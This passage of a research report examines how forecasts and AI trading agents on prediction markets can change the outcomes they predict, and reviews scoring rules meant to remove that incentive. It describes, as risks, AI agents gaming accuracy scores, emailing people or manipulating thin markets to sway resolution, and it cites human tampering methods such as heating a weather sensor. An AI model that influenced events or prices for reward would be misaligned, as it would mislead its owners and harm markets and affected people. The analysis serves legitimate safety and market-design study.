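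### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, uses the example of the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants believed him and repented, so the city survived and the prediction turned out to be wrong. Levmore's modern example is a teacher who warns a student of likely failure, which leads the student to study harder and pass. In the opposite case, a central bank predicts a recession and businesses respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely.

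In hospitals, a prediction can help prevent or cause the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital. A high-risk prediction can lead staff to arrange extra care, which prevents the return. Other models predict whether a patient will die. If the predicted risk is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

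A forecaster scored on outcomes would have a bad incentive in the first case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has an 80% chance of returning to hospital and that a follow-up programme would cut this to 20%. The hospital enrols everyone whose forecast risk is 60% or more.

| Forecast | What the hospital does | Resulting chance of return | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Enrols the patient | 20% | 0.520 |
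| 60% | Enrols the patient | 20% | 0.320 |
| 59% | Does nothing | 80% | 0.204 |

A forecast of 60% or more puts the patient in the programme, which cuts the chance of return from 80% to 20%, so no single forecast can be accurate. The best-scoring forecast is 59%, which keeps the patient out. A forecast of 80%, the patient's actual risk without help, scores far worse. Forecasts can be accurate only on average. If the forecaster said 59% for two-thirds of such patients and 60% for the rest, 60% of them would return.

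Levmore argues that the only fair way to test a prophet is to keep the predictions secret or to ask about natural events that would have happened anyway. Otherwise, a prophet looks incompetent when a warning prevents the harm and wise when the warning causes it. A public ranking of AI forecasters would have the same flaw.

### Do election forecasts change votes?

Elections have the best evidence on published forecasts, though most of it concerns turnout. In a standard model from 1968 by the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, a person votes if

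P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of one's side winning, D is the sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that one side is almost certain to win lowers P.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested this in two experiments in *Projecting Confidence*. In the first, they showed 4,151 members of an American survey panel either a candidate's chance of winning or the same information as an expected share of the vote. Seeing the chance of winning made people more certain that the leader would win, and about one in ten mistook it for a vote share, so that an 85% chance would look like a landslide. In the second, a game that simulated elections, players voted less as the stated odds moved away from 50:50, but projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

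For real elections, Westwood and colleagues rely on two other kinds of evidence. Turnout in French overseas territories fell by 12 percentage points when people there voted after exit polls were released. That is a large effect, but an exit poll is much closer to a result than a forecast is. In American surveys, people who expected one candidate to win by "quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who care less about politics also pay less attention to how close a race is.

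A field study suggests a small effect in the opposite direction. In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed 1,327 people in 15 states live forecasts of the elections for governor during the 2022 American midterms. The forecasts heightened emotions and slightly increased people's stated intention to take part. The two findings are compatible, because a forecast can make an election more exciting and also make voting seem less necessary. Neither study establishes how many real votes a forecast changes, because the field study measured intentions and the votes in the game had no political consequences.

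The effect is probably modest, by a rough calculation. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, and a forecast convinces an extra fifth of that candidate's supporters that the race is over. If those supporters become 2.5% less likely to vote, the candidate loses 0.5% of their votes and the lead shrinks from 4 points to about 3.75. With the polling error assumed above, the chance of winning falls from 78.8% to 77.3%. The forecast has made the win it predicted slightly less likely, so a forecaster who understood this would score best by sounding a little less confident than the polls justify. If turnout fell equally among both candidates' supporters, the effect would largely cancel out.

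### What AI persuasion could add

A forecaster that can talk to people can influence them more than one that only publishes a number. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, AI moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing.

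The fourth experiment resembles this report's running example of a fundraising campaign. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person, and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence. An AI that had forecast the campaign's success could therefore do more to make it happen by talking to donors than most published forecasts could.

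But the effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to give. So a forecaster would gain most by persuading people shortly before a question resolved.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A probability published alone includes no supporting claims, so adding several pages of reasons probably makes a forecast much more persuasive.

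These participants had agreed to a long conversation with a persuader, which people rarely do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, and randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

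| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden campaign had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its targets had heard anything about the subject, and the figure reached 60% only after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform. Users who gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so limited reach was not the only problem. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

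If the central estimates are right, open conversations with 1% of voters would move total support as much as a hidden campaign aimed at 21% of voters. Either would raise the chance of winning a referendum tied in the polls by about 3 percentage points. This again assumes a polling error of 5 points on the lead, and also that the effect lasts until the vote.

The researchers in both studies told the AI to persuade, and neither study tested a forecast. The results show what a forecaster with access to people could achieve if it tried to persuade them, but they give no evidence that it would try.

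### Forecasts that move prices

Traders are the people most likely to act quickly on a forecast. Westwood and colleagues describe how, on the night of the 2018 US midterms, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds temporarily rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders, at least on PredictIt, may have independently made the same mistake from the same counts. But financial experts attributed the bond movement to the forecast, partly because little else was happening at that hour.

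This is also some of the better evidence of how automated forecasts affect human forecasters, because the traders were in effect forecasting the same election. A faulty number from a respected model appears to have misled them within minutes.

The forecast would have changed the answer to a question about the PredictIt price that evening, though it did not change who won the House. ForecastBench originally scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast, so a price temporarily served as the outcome there too. Some of these prices are easy to move. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and found that 87% held less than $10,000. Larger markets also move. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised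 Trump's odds on Polymarket.

Prices could influence the event if voters treat them as news. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* reports the worry that long odds will discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. This is still only a worry, though the turnout experiments make it plausible.

Short-term questions about cryptocurrency prices have a different weakness, because a brief trade at the deadline can decide them. Carter (2026) reports in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* that Polymarket began settling such questions for seven currencies on an average price over time in August 2026. If the average covered 60 seconds, a 1% spike lasting three seconds would move the average by only 0.05%.

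### Questions that only an action can change

Weather questions are safe from the influence of a published forecast, because the temperature stays the same however many people see it. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that The Weather Channel's app will show Kalshi's market odds, and that Kalshi will settle some of its weather markets with The Weather Company's data. Because weather questions resolve on a measurement, someone can still influence the result by changing that measurement.

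Someone may have tampered with a weather sensor in Paris to win bets. On 6 April 2026, the official sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport registered 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, and a Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22. It happened again on 15 April, when another winning bet paid $20,000, according to CNN. Betting volume on each of those days was more than double the usual, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The French weather service inspected the station and complained to the airport police about possible tampering. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, NPR (2026) reported, and people on weather forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Nobody had confirmed the cause at the time of these reports.

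A narrow band makes such tampering effective. If the forecast for the London question is 37.5°F with a typical error of 2 degrees, the chance that the rounded temperature will be 37 or 38 is about 38%. Someone who could warm the sensor by up to one degree when needed would raise that chance to 53%, and someone who could warm it by any amount would raise it to 69%. In the remaining 31% of cases, the temperature is already too high, and a hairdryer cannot cool the sensor.

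Wildfires are open to more dangerous influence, because anyone with a match can start one. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that these bets could lead to disaster. A published forecast of a large fire might also make one less likely, by bringing in fire crews early.

One person can settle other questions by speaking. At the end of Coinbase's earnings call in October 2025, chief executive Brian Armstrong recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had bet $84,000 on which words would come up. According to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*, Armstrong said on the call that the market had been a distraction, and later said that a colleague had posted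 a link to it.

Armstrong apparently read out the whole list regardless of the odds on each word. If so, a forecaster could not have gained by exaggerating a word's probability, but it could have gained by sending him the link to the question, because the outcome depended on whether he saw it.

The person who records an event can also come under pressure. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in open ground near Jerusalem. People had bet on whether a missile would strike Israel that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes death threats from bettors who wanted the story rewritten. One message, which The Washington Post (2026) reviewed, read, "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie". Fabian refused, and Polymarket blocked the accounts involved. Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately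 and would not change it* puts the amount at stake at $23 million.

In another case, somebody did change the record. Polymarket was using a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, to settle whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. The map briefly showed a Russian advance, which disappeared after the market resolved, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. In its statement, ISW (2025) apologised for the unauthorised edit but did not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft reports that Polymarket had already paid the winners. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove why somebody made the edit.

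People were responsible in every case where the cause is known, and the sources contain no evidence implicating an AI forecaster in any case. Most of the suspected motives also involved profiting from a bet, a motive that a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would not have. But the cases show that the answers to these questions can be changed with little effort, sometimes by a single person. A forecasting agent with email could even do a mild version of this by accident, if it wrote to a reporter to check a detail and the story was then corrected in a way that changed how the question resolved.

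### Five questions rated

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases. A 0 means there is no practical way to change the answer. A 1 means somebody could change it only with luck, with great effort, or if the result was close. A 2 means somebody could often settle it with little effort.

| Question | By publishing a forecast | By acting on the event | By acting on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
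| London's highest temperature will be 37–38°F | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Southampton will win | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A chief executive will say "Web3" on an earnings call | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The favourite will win a close election for governor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A laboratory's next model will score above 80% on a coding test | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The temperature question gets a 2 because someone could warm the sensor with a cheap hairdryer, and the band is narrow enough that a small change in the reading could alter the outcome. A program would need a person at the airport or access to the data feed, so the rating is lower for a forecaster that can only search the web. The Southampton question gets a 1 for action because fixing a match is possible but expensive and risky.

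A published forecast can influence the earnings call only if the speaker happens to see it, while emailing the speaker a link to the question might be enough. For the election, forecasts and persuasion both have small effects, which matter only in a close race. Many people check the vote count, so the record gets a 0.

The rating of 2 for the laboratory question applies if the laboratory also uses the forecaster in its research, because the model could then help produce the score it had predicted. An outsider's forecaster would get a 0 or 1.

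For a forecaster that can only publish, only the first column applies, and no question there rates above 1. An agent that can also act needs only one workable route to influence an outcome, so each question's rating is the highest number in its row. By that measure, the temperature question rates as high as the earnings call.

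## Language-model agents that trade on prediction markets

Most of the suspected motives in the tampering cases involved a bet. Language-model agents now place such bets too, in markets that have become very large. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026. A trading agent earns profit instead of a score, and the more shares it buys, the more it would gain from influencing the event.

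### From a probability to an order

A yes-share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a no-share pays the reverse. A price of 60 cents for a yes-share therefore corresponds to a market probability of about 60%. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents per share before costs. The agent can hold the share until the question resolves or sell it earlier.

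Trading costs reduce this edge. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sellers often ask 2 to 5 cents more than buyers offer. An agent that buys at 50 cents and could resell only at 48 has already lost 2 cents. The exchange may also charge a fee, and an order can fail because nobody will trade at the price it names.

The agent must also decide how much to buy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, which trades on Polymarket as follows:

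1. Software scans the markets, drops those with too little money or unclear rules, and collects recent news on the rest.
2. A language model estimates each probability.
3. The software ranks the possible trades by expected return per dollar per month, so that a small edge that pays out next week can beat a larger one that ties up money until next year.
4. A formula sets the stake.
5. Fixed checks reject any order that would exceed limits on the size of one trade, the total at risk or the money riding on one event.

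The formula is a cautious version of the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. For a probability p and a price m, Raven-Agent stakes

¼ × (p − m)/(1 − m) × bankroll.

It uses a quarter of the full Kelly stake because p is only an estimate. With a bankroll of $1,000, a forecast of 70% and a price of 61 cents, the stake is about $58. That buys 94 shares, with an expected profit of $8.46. If only 50 shares are on offer at 61 cents and the other 44 cost 66 cents, the expected profit falls to $6.26. Many markets are thin enough for this to matter. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median total trading volume of $82,000.

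The trading rule can matter as much as the forecasts. Wang and colleagues applied five rules to the same archive of Raven-Agent's forecasts, and the returns ranged from −55.5% to +15.9%. The worst rule bet the most where the agent's forecast was furthest from the market price. Across the archive, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The agent may still forecast reasonably well overall, because the archive contains only questions on which its forecast disagreed with the market price, and large disagreements are often the agent's mistake. The full Raven-Agent rule was the only profitable one, but the test covered just 42 trades.

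### How well the agents trade

Public trials with real money provide the best evidence, because their operators publish the losses as well as the gains. Virtual bets on future events are the next best, followed by simulated bets on past events. Founders' stories about their own profits are the weakest evidence, though they include by far the largest returns.

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model could search the web, keep notes and place orders every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 lost 20.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9%. For the last four weeks, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from all of the exchange's markets. They lost only 1.1% on average there, but they traded far less, and one made no trades.

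Newer models have replaced all six, so these losses are a poor guide to what the best agents could earn now. The trial also mostly tested temperature forecasting, because between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions were on the weather.

A version of Grok 4.20 led early in the trial and was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later, it lost 9% in one session when several related bets went wrong together, and it finished the trial down 20%. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) observes that most evaluations of trading agents last only hours to days, so they could miss a reversal like this one. Raven-Agent's live account was up $53.92 after 20 predictions, which is too few to tell skill from luck.

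In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models bet virtual money on the tournament's 104 matches. A day before each kick-off, the models researched the match, gave probabilities and staked up to $100. Bets paid out at bookmakers' odds.

| Model | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return | Share of bets against the favourite |
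|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |

The models' returns differed widely, although their forecasts barely did. All four gave the same result the highest probability in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the bookmakers' odds. Their returns differed because some bet against the favourite more often than others, and favourites won more often in this tournament than their odds implied. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models earned. Chance alone would typically shift the return on 104 such bets by about 8 percentage points, so even Grok's 10.3% return is weak evidence of skill.

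Turtel and colleagues simulated trades on the 1,265 resolved Polymarket questions they had used to test their trained model. For each question, the model bought one share of whichever side it thought was underpriced, at the last quoted price plus a cent for costs. The trained model made $52 on a total outlay of $433, and OpenAI's o1 made $39. If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so the trained model's profit is probably not due to luck alone. Its $13 lead over o1 could easily be. If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

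Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price strongly favored one outcome, the model did no better than chance. The simulation assumes that the model could always have bought one share near the last price, and it does not measure how many more the model could have bought.

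Other results are similar to Prediction Arena's. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that eight leading AI systems bet on a virtual re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League season, and that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training a model to predict more accurately made its trading returns worse, with the most accurate version losing 14.8%.

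### Luck, and losses that nobody reports

Alexander met one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both, but provides no trading records for either and acknowledges that luck could explain the second founder's returns.

If every bet is at fair odds, the expected size of the bankroll never changes, so no strategy can turn $35 into $2 million with a probability above 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a single founder's result, unless tens of thousands of people were trying. A 25% gain is much easier to get by luck, because a trader betting at fair odds can have up to an 80% chance of it by accepting a 20% chance of losing everything. Such a gain is weak evidence of skill without a record of the risks taken to get it.

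The bound also assumes that the founder started with only the $35. If he had added money later, or had first lost the money in other accounts, the true multiple would be smaller. But a real edge in small, badly priced markets is also a plausible explanation. When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

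People who make a profit have more reason to talk about their results than people who lose money. If 1,000 people ran agents with no skill, and each had an even chance of making a profit in any month, about one would make money ten months in a row. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis in which more than half of the accounts that bet on those elections lost money.

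### What influence is worth to an agent with 10,000 shares

Suppose an agent holds n yes-shares and the event's true chance is q. The shares will pay n × q dollars on average, so raising the chance by Δ adds

n × Δ

dollars to the agent's expected wealth. Neither the price it paid nor what it honestly believes appears in the formula.

If an agent holds 10,000 shares that each pay $1 if an event happens, its expected payout rises by $100 for each percentage point added to the event's probability. Under the Brier score, the expected score of a forecaster with a fixed report p changes by 2p − 1 per unit of added probability, so the forecaster's incentive depends on its forecast.

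| Forecast | Brier gain from making the event one point likelier | Gain on 10,000 yes-shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.008 | $100 |
| 50% | 0 | $100 |
| 60% | 0.002 | $100 |
| 90% | 0.008 | $100 |

The trader wants the event to happen in every row. If it held no-shares instead, it would want to prevent it.

The Brier gain is also limited. An honest forecaster's expected score is between 0 and 0.25, where lower is better, so complete control over an event improves it by at most 0.25. A trader's gain has no such limit because it grows with the number of shares held. If a trader bought 10,000 shares at 60 cents when the event's chance was also 60%, making the event certain would be worth $4,000. With 100,000 shares, it would be worth $40,000.

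An agent that expects to influence an event will also buy more shares. Raven-Agent's formula, which is meant to control risk, gives a stake of zero when the price is 60 cents and the true chance is 60%. If the agent plans to raise the chance to 95% and enters 95% into the formula, the stake becomes 22% of its bankroll.

Rewarding profit also weakens a protection that accuracy scores provide in live training. When several rollouts share one outcome under the Brier score, a rollout that changes the event's probability and adjusts its forecast to match outscores the others on average by only the square of that change, or 0.0001 for one percentage point. If the reward is profit, and the rollout that acts buys 10,000 shares at a fair price while each of the others buys 1,000, a one-point change earns it $90 more than each of the others on average, and a ten-point change earns it $900 more. The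 one-point change therefore produces a tenth of the lead that the ten-point change does, compared with a hundredth under the Brier score. If the action fails, buying the extra shares at a fair price also costs nothing on average, whereas an exaggerated forecast worsens the expected Brier score.

None of the systems described here trains a model on live profits. Wang and colleagues consider large-scale training on live markets infeasible because every exploratory trade spends real money. The models in Prediction Arena were not updated during the trial, but their prompts included summaries of recent winning and losing patterns, and they could write notes for later. An agent could in principle use the summaries and notes to learn that some action had been profitable.

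### When the market price is the reward

Many evaluations value open positions at the current market price, before the questions resolve. This gives the agent a reason to move the price even if doing so has no effect on the event.

Suppose the agent with 10,000 shares is in a thin market with a price of 60 cents, and its reward depends on the latest trading price. It buys 500 more shares at an average of 65 cents, and the last trade is at 70 cents. Its original shares are now worth $1,000 more on paper and the new ones $25 more, so its reward rises by $1,025. The event still has a 60% chance, so if the agent were instead rewarded for holding everything until the question resolves, the extra shares would lower its expected reward by $25.

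Prediction Arena ranks its models by account value, including open positions, so it does use the price as a reward. However, it values those positions at the bid, the highest price a buyer is currently offering. Buying shares uses up sellers' offers and doesn't directly raise the bid, and the models in the trial could not place standing orders of their own. They could have raised the bid only by persuading others to offer more. Zhang and colleagues plan to add standing orders, which would make it easier for an agent to inflate the value of its holdings.

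### Four ways to profit from a question

| Practice | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trading | An agent studies public weather data and buys underpriced shares | Moves the price towards the true chance |
| Price manipulation | An agent buys in a thin market to raise the value of its other shares | Moves the price away from the true chance |
| Outcome influence | An agent bets that a chief executive will say "Web3", then emails them a link to the question | Changes the event, or the record of it |
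| Use of inside information | An agent trades on an unannounced decision that it found in its user's inbox | Moves the price towards the true chance, using information the trader had no right to exploit |

Price manipulation tends to leave a visible trace because the price jumps and then falls back. The other three can look alike in trading records because in each case an account buys early and the event then happens. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that trading on inside information is rampant on Polymarket. An agent that had influenced events could easily be mistaken for a well-informed trader. Telling them apart requires a record of what the agent read and did.

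One agent can also combine several practices. For example, an assistant that schedules a company's product launches would have inside information about launch dates and some power to change them.

### Rules for markets and for the owners of agents

US derivatives law requires regulated exchanges such as Kalshi to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. It also prohibits price manipulation and trading on information obtained by fraud or in breach of a duty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Assassination contracts are the extreme case of influencing an outcome, because someone could profit by killing the target. A contract on which words a chief executive will use involves none of these activities, even though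 the executive alone can decide the outcome.

Both sets of rules are changing. On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts involving the listed activities (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). Its November rule on data covers certain contracts for which traders put up the full cost in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and futures-style reporting begins on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

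Limits on position size directly cap n, and they have become much looser. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* contrasts PredictIt, which capped each trader at $3,500 per market in 2025, with Kalshi, which announced in 2024 that it could handle individual trades of up to $100 million. At 60 cents a share, $3,500 buys a stake worth about $58 for each percentage point of probability. A $100 million trade would buy one worth about $1.7 million per point, in the unlikely case that the price stayed at 60 cents.

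When software trades, the account still belongs to a person or company, so responsibility starts with them. How much they knew about the trades depends on the product. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, describes a cautious design from the investing app Public. A customer explains a strategy to the AI, which turns it into a visual plan. After the customer approves the plan, it runs as fixed code that can't trade outside the chosen conditions, so the customer has in effect approved every trade in advance.

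The owner of a more autonomous agent approves only a goal, such as making money. If the agent emails a company about a question it has bet on, the owner may not know about the email or have wanted it sent. This matters because manipulation cases usually depend on whether somebody acted intentionally or recklessly. Better identity data will help investigators find the owner, but they would need the agent's logs to find out why it acted.

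Written instructions may not be enough to prevent such behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that the models in Prediction Arena often did not follow the risk guidance in their prompts, and that only the limits built into the software worked.

### Do other traders and small stakes prevent interference?

There is no documented case of a language-model trader changing the outcome of an event it had bet on. The trials measured returns and did not test for influence, but their design made influence unlikely. In Prediction Arena, for example, the agents could use only the exchange, a search tool and their notes, and most of their settled bets were on the weather.

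One argument for expecting little interference is that other traders profit by correcting prices. If somebody pushes a price to 70 cents when the true chance is 60%, anyone who sells at 70 expects to gain 10 cents a share. According to Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, Kalshi recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds to make offers in its markets. These firms are well equipped to spot such errors. In simulations reported in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a rich trader with a mistaken view could move the price only temporarily. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

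Traders that use similar language models may be worse at correcting one another's errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten agents into simulated markets and found that they tended to be right or wrong together. By a standard formula, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

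Correction by other traders works against price manipulation but not against influence on the outcome. If an agent raises an event's chance from 60% to 95%, well-informed traders will push the price towards 95 cents. An efficient market therefore lets the agent profit from its influence sooner, by selling before the question resolves.

The argument that the stakes are small is stronger for now. Prediction Arena limited each model to 15% of its account per market, or $1,500 at the start. That buys 2,500 shares at 60 cents each, so raising the event's probability by ten points would be worth $250. Zhang and colleagues also say that the models' positions were too small to move prices materially. Questions that one person can settle often attract little money, which limits how many shares an agent could buy before its own purchases raised the price.

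However, $250 is a small incentive only when interfering takes considerable effort or risk. A person who tampers with a sensor has to travel to it and risks prosecution. An agent that can already send email can send one more with almost no effort, so even a few dollars could make the message worthwhile unless the agent's owner has built in some penalty.

Running many agents does not automatically give each one a stronger incentive to influence events. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes 3,505 user-funded agents that ran on the same Qwen model and traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. If that many agents each held 100 yes-shares in one event, making the event one percentage point more likely would be worth about $3,500 to the group but only $1 to the agent that did it. The larger sum would matter if the agents coordinated, or if a developer rewarded them for their combined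 profit.

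## Scoring methods meant to remove the reward for influence

Accuracy scores still reward influence, though less than trading profits do. Researchers have proposed removing that reward by changing the scoring formula, the question, the competition between forecasters, the choice of which forecasts to score, or the training itself. None of their papers tests its method on real forecasting questions, and most deal only with the published forecast, not with what a model does while researching it.

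### How far a better formula can go

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast will affect the event and reports whatever gives the best expected score. The person who sets the score does not know this effect. A forecast is honest if it matches the event's probability once the forecast is published. The researchers prove that for any strictly proper score and any forecast between 0% and 100%, the event can respond in a way that makes that forecast the only honest one but gives a dishonest forecast a better expected score. This can happen even when raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the event's probability by less than a point.

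If the event's response to the forecast is a smooth curve drawn at random, then under some technical conditions an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never has the best score. A small exaggeration reduces accuracy very little, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of a more predictable event grows in proportion to the exaggeration. In the fundraising example, exaggerating by one point worsens the score by about 0.00005 through lost accuracy and improves it by about 0.0013 through greater predictability.

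The size of the distortion depends on the strength of the influence. Let L be the most that one extra point of forecast can move the event's chance, in points. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring report p is wrong by at most

L × |p − 0.5|.

If L is 0.1, a forecaster that reports 90% is off by at most 4 points. Few forecasts today have enough readers to move an event even that much, so the distortion is probably small for most questions. It was larger in simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen responses, where the average straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones was 0.10.

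For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows an upper limit on L can use an exponential score to make the error as small as they like. The stakes rise so steeply with the reported probability that the penalty for exaggerating is always large compared with the gain. In the fundraising example, such a score could cut the error from 11 points to 1. But misreporting a 75% chance would then be penalized about 3.3 million times as heavily as misreporting a 25% chance by the same amount, so training would give a model little incentive to learn about the less likely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance. No proper score can give the guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes.

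Even the exponential score does not solve the bank-run problem, because it still favours either the highest or the lowest forecast when several would be honest.

### Asking what would happen under each response

A forecast usually changes an event by changing what somebody does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) therefore studies forecasts that give a separate probability for each action people might take. Suppose social distancing would prevent a surge in Covid cases, and the government will impose distancing if it reads that a surge is likely. Any single forecast will then be wrong. But forecasting a surge without distancing and no surge with it will be correct whatever the government decides.

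This works only if the chosen condition covers every way the forecast could affect the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a professor who asks how enjoyable lunch would be at each nearby restaurant. A pessimistic forecast for one restaurant could lead the professor to order something cheap there, which would make the forecast come true. To prevent this, the options would have to specify the dish as well as the restaurant.

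Even with a complete list, an ordinary proper score can reward lying. In another of Hudson's examples, a type of intensive-care patient has a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the hospital gives the extra care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely reports a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds that care, and the forecaster is scored only on its accurate 90% forecast. Its expected score improves to 0.09 because deaths are easier to predict without the extra care.

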